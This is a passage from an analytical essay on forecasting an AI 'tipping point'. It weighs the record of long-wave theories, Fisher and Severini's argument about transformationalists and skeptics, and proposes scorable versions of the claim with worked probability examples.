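The frameworks are a small sample of famous theories. Ten of the cycle forecasts scored earlier had come due and were clear enough to judge, and none clearly beat a simple alternative. If such forecasts beat the alternative one time in five, ten independent forecasts would still all fail to beat it 11% of the time. These ten came from only five sources, and five independent forecasts would all fail 33% of the time. Fame could bias the sample either way, since von Foerster is known for a spectacular miss and Kondratiev for an apparent success. The record is too uncertain to show that the frameworks are worthless or to support a confident forecast.

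Many AI forecasters extend measured trends instead of using historical analogies, so they can argue that the failures of long-wave theory don't apply to them. This is a good defence of the pace claim, because extending trends has recently beaten more cautious methods. It doesn't cover the tipping claim, because predicting a threshold requires evidence about where the trend will change, and a smooth trend contains little such evidence.

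Forecasters have also underestimated AI lately, as Todd's scoring and Greenblatt's figure both show. That is good reason to raise estimates of future capabilities. But the same forecasters were about right on GDP and employment, so there is less reason to raise estimates of impact.

A crisis isn't unlikely just because nobody can date it. Ocean scientists take a collapse of the Atlantic circulation seriously although they can't say when it would happen. Someone who takes a similar view of AI could give a yearly chance instead of a date. A 3% chance each year, for example, adds up to 26% over ten years. This position is reasonable, but anyone who takes it gives up the claim that the tipping point can be dated, and still needs evidence for the 3%.

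Precaution may be right without a forecast. Suppose a tipping point would cause 100 units of damage and a safety measure would halve that damage. If the measure costs 5 units, it is worthwhile when the chance of a tipping point is above 10%, so a reader who puts the chance at 20% and one who puts it at 29% should both support it. If it costs 12 units, the chance has to exceed 24%, and only the second reader should support it. The frameworks' record therefore matters mainly for expensive measures.

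### Fisher and Severini's argument

Mark Fisher and John Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, think that technical evidence can't settle the dispute. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, contrast "transformationalists", who expect advanced AI to remake society, with "skeptics", who doubt it. They argue that the two camps disagree about three questions that science can't answer:

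1. Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could we recognise it?
2. Over what period can anyone predict technological change?
3. Will innovations come faster than the bottlenecks that hold them back?

If bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, the result is stagnation. If both multiply at the same rate, growth stays roughly steady. If innovations multiply faster, each one makes the next easier and growth becomes explosive.

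Predictions of runaway progress have failed, and so have sceptical ones. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis, a sceptic, fitted an S-curve in 2005 and expected internet use to level off at about 72%, but the American figure is now about 92%. Both men relied on a curve without understanding its causes well enough.

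Some parts of the argument have held up better than others. Whether AI is truly intelligent matters less now that it solves open mathematical problems and measurably speeds up research, because society will feel those effects either way. The question about time frames is also easier to answer now. Forecasting 2027 doesn't require a theory of all history, and the AI Futures Project's forecast for that year relies on an estimate of what is happening inside one company.

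The question about bottlenecks remains open, though part of it can now be measured. Inside one AI company, innovations currently seem to be outpacing the bottlenecks. The evidence from the wider economy is less encouraging. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study which estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so society has to keep increasing its research effort to keep progress steady. AI might supply that effort, but coding benchmarks cannot show whether it can do so in medicine or construction.

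Fisher and Severini place a heavy burden of proof on transformationalists, who need favourable answers to all three questions. This is right for someone who calls a transformation inevitable. But a sceptic who is certain that progress will soon stall is also predicting the course of history, and the events of 2026 make that prediction harder to defend.

They also point out that belief in advanced AI can help bring it about, because companies and governments that think it inevitable will race to build it first. This feedback complicates the case for precaution, because a confident forecast of a tipping point may persuade some governments to slow down and others to hurry.

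### How to restate the claim

A scorable version of the tipping claim needs an observable for each part. These versions are examples, and the exact numbers matter less than fixing them in advance:

| Part of the claim | Scorable version | Simple rival |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | By November 2027, AI completes tasks that take people ten working weeks | Half as many doublings, or about three weeks |
| Impact | By the end of 2029, employment in a named occupation falls by 20% relative to total employment | The trend of the previous five years continues |
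| Feedback | In late 2027, METR's method gives a speed-up of at least 3, with AI causing more than half of it | The speed-up stays near 1.9 |
| Threshold | Across a fixed list of industries, adoption jumps once a stated share of competitors have adopted AI | Adoption follows S-curves without a jump |
| Persistence | Adoption in those industries stays high after the price of AI rises substantially | Adoption falls back as the price rises |

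The forecaster should attach a probability to each version, name an outside scorer and keep the original date on record after any revision. The threshold version is the hardest to test, because common shocks could make many companies adopt AI at once even if the companies don't influence one another. Researchers would have to compare industries where companies can see their competitors' choices with industries where they cannot.

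The feedback version would provide the most evidence within a year. Suppose a theorist gives a 60% chance that the speed-up reaches 3, a sceptic gives 15%, and a reader is initially 20% confident that the theorist is right rather than the sceptic. If the speed-up reaches 3, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the reader's confidence should rise to 50%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.47 and their confidence should fall to about 11%.
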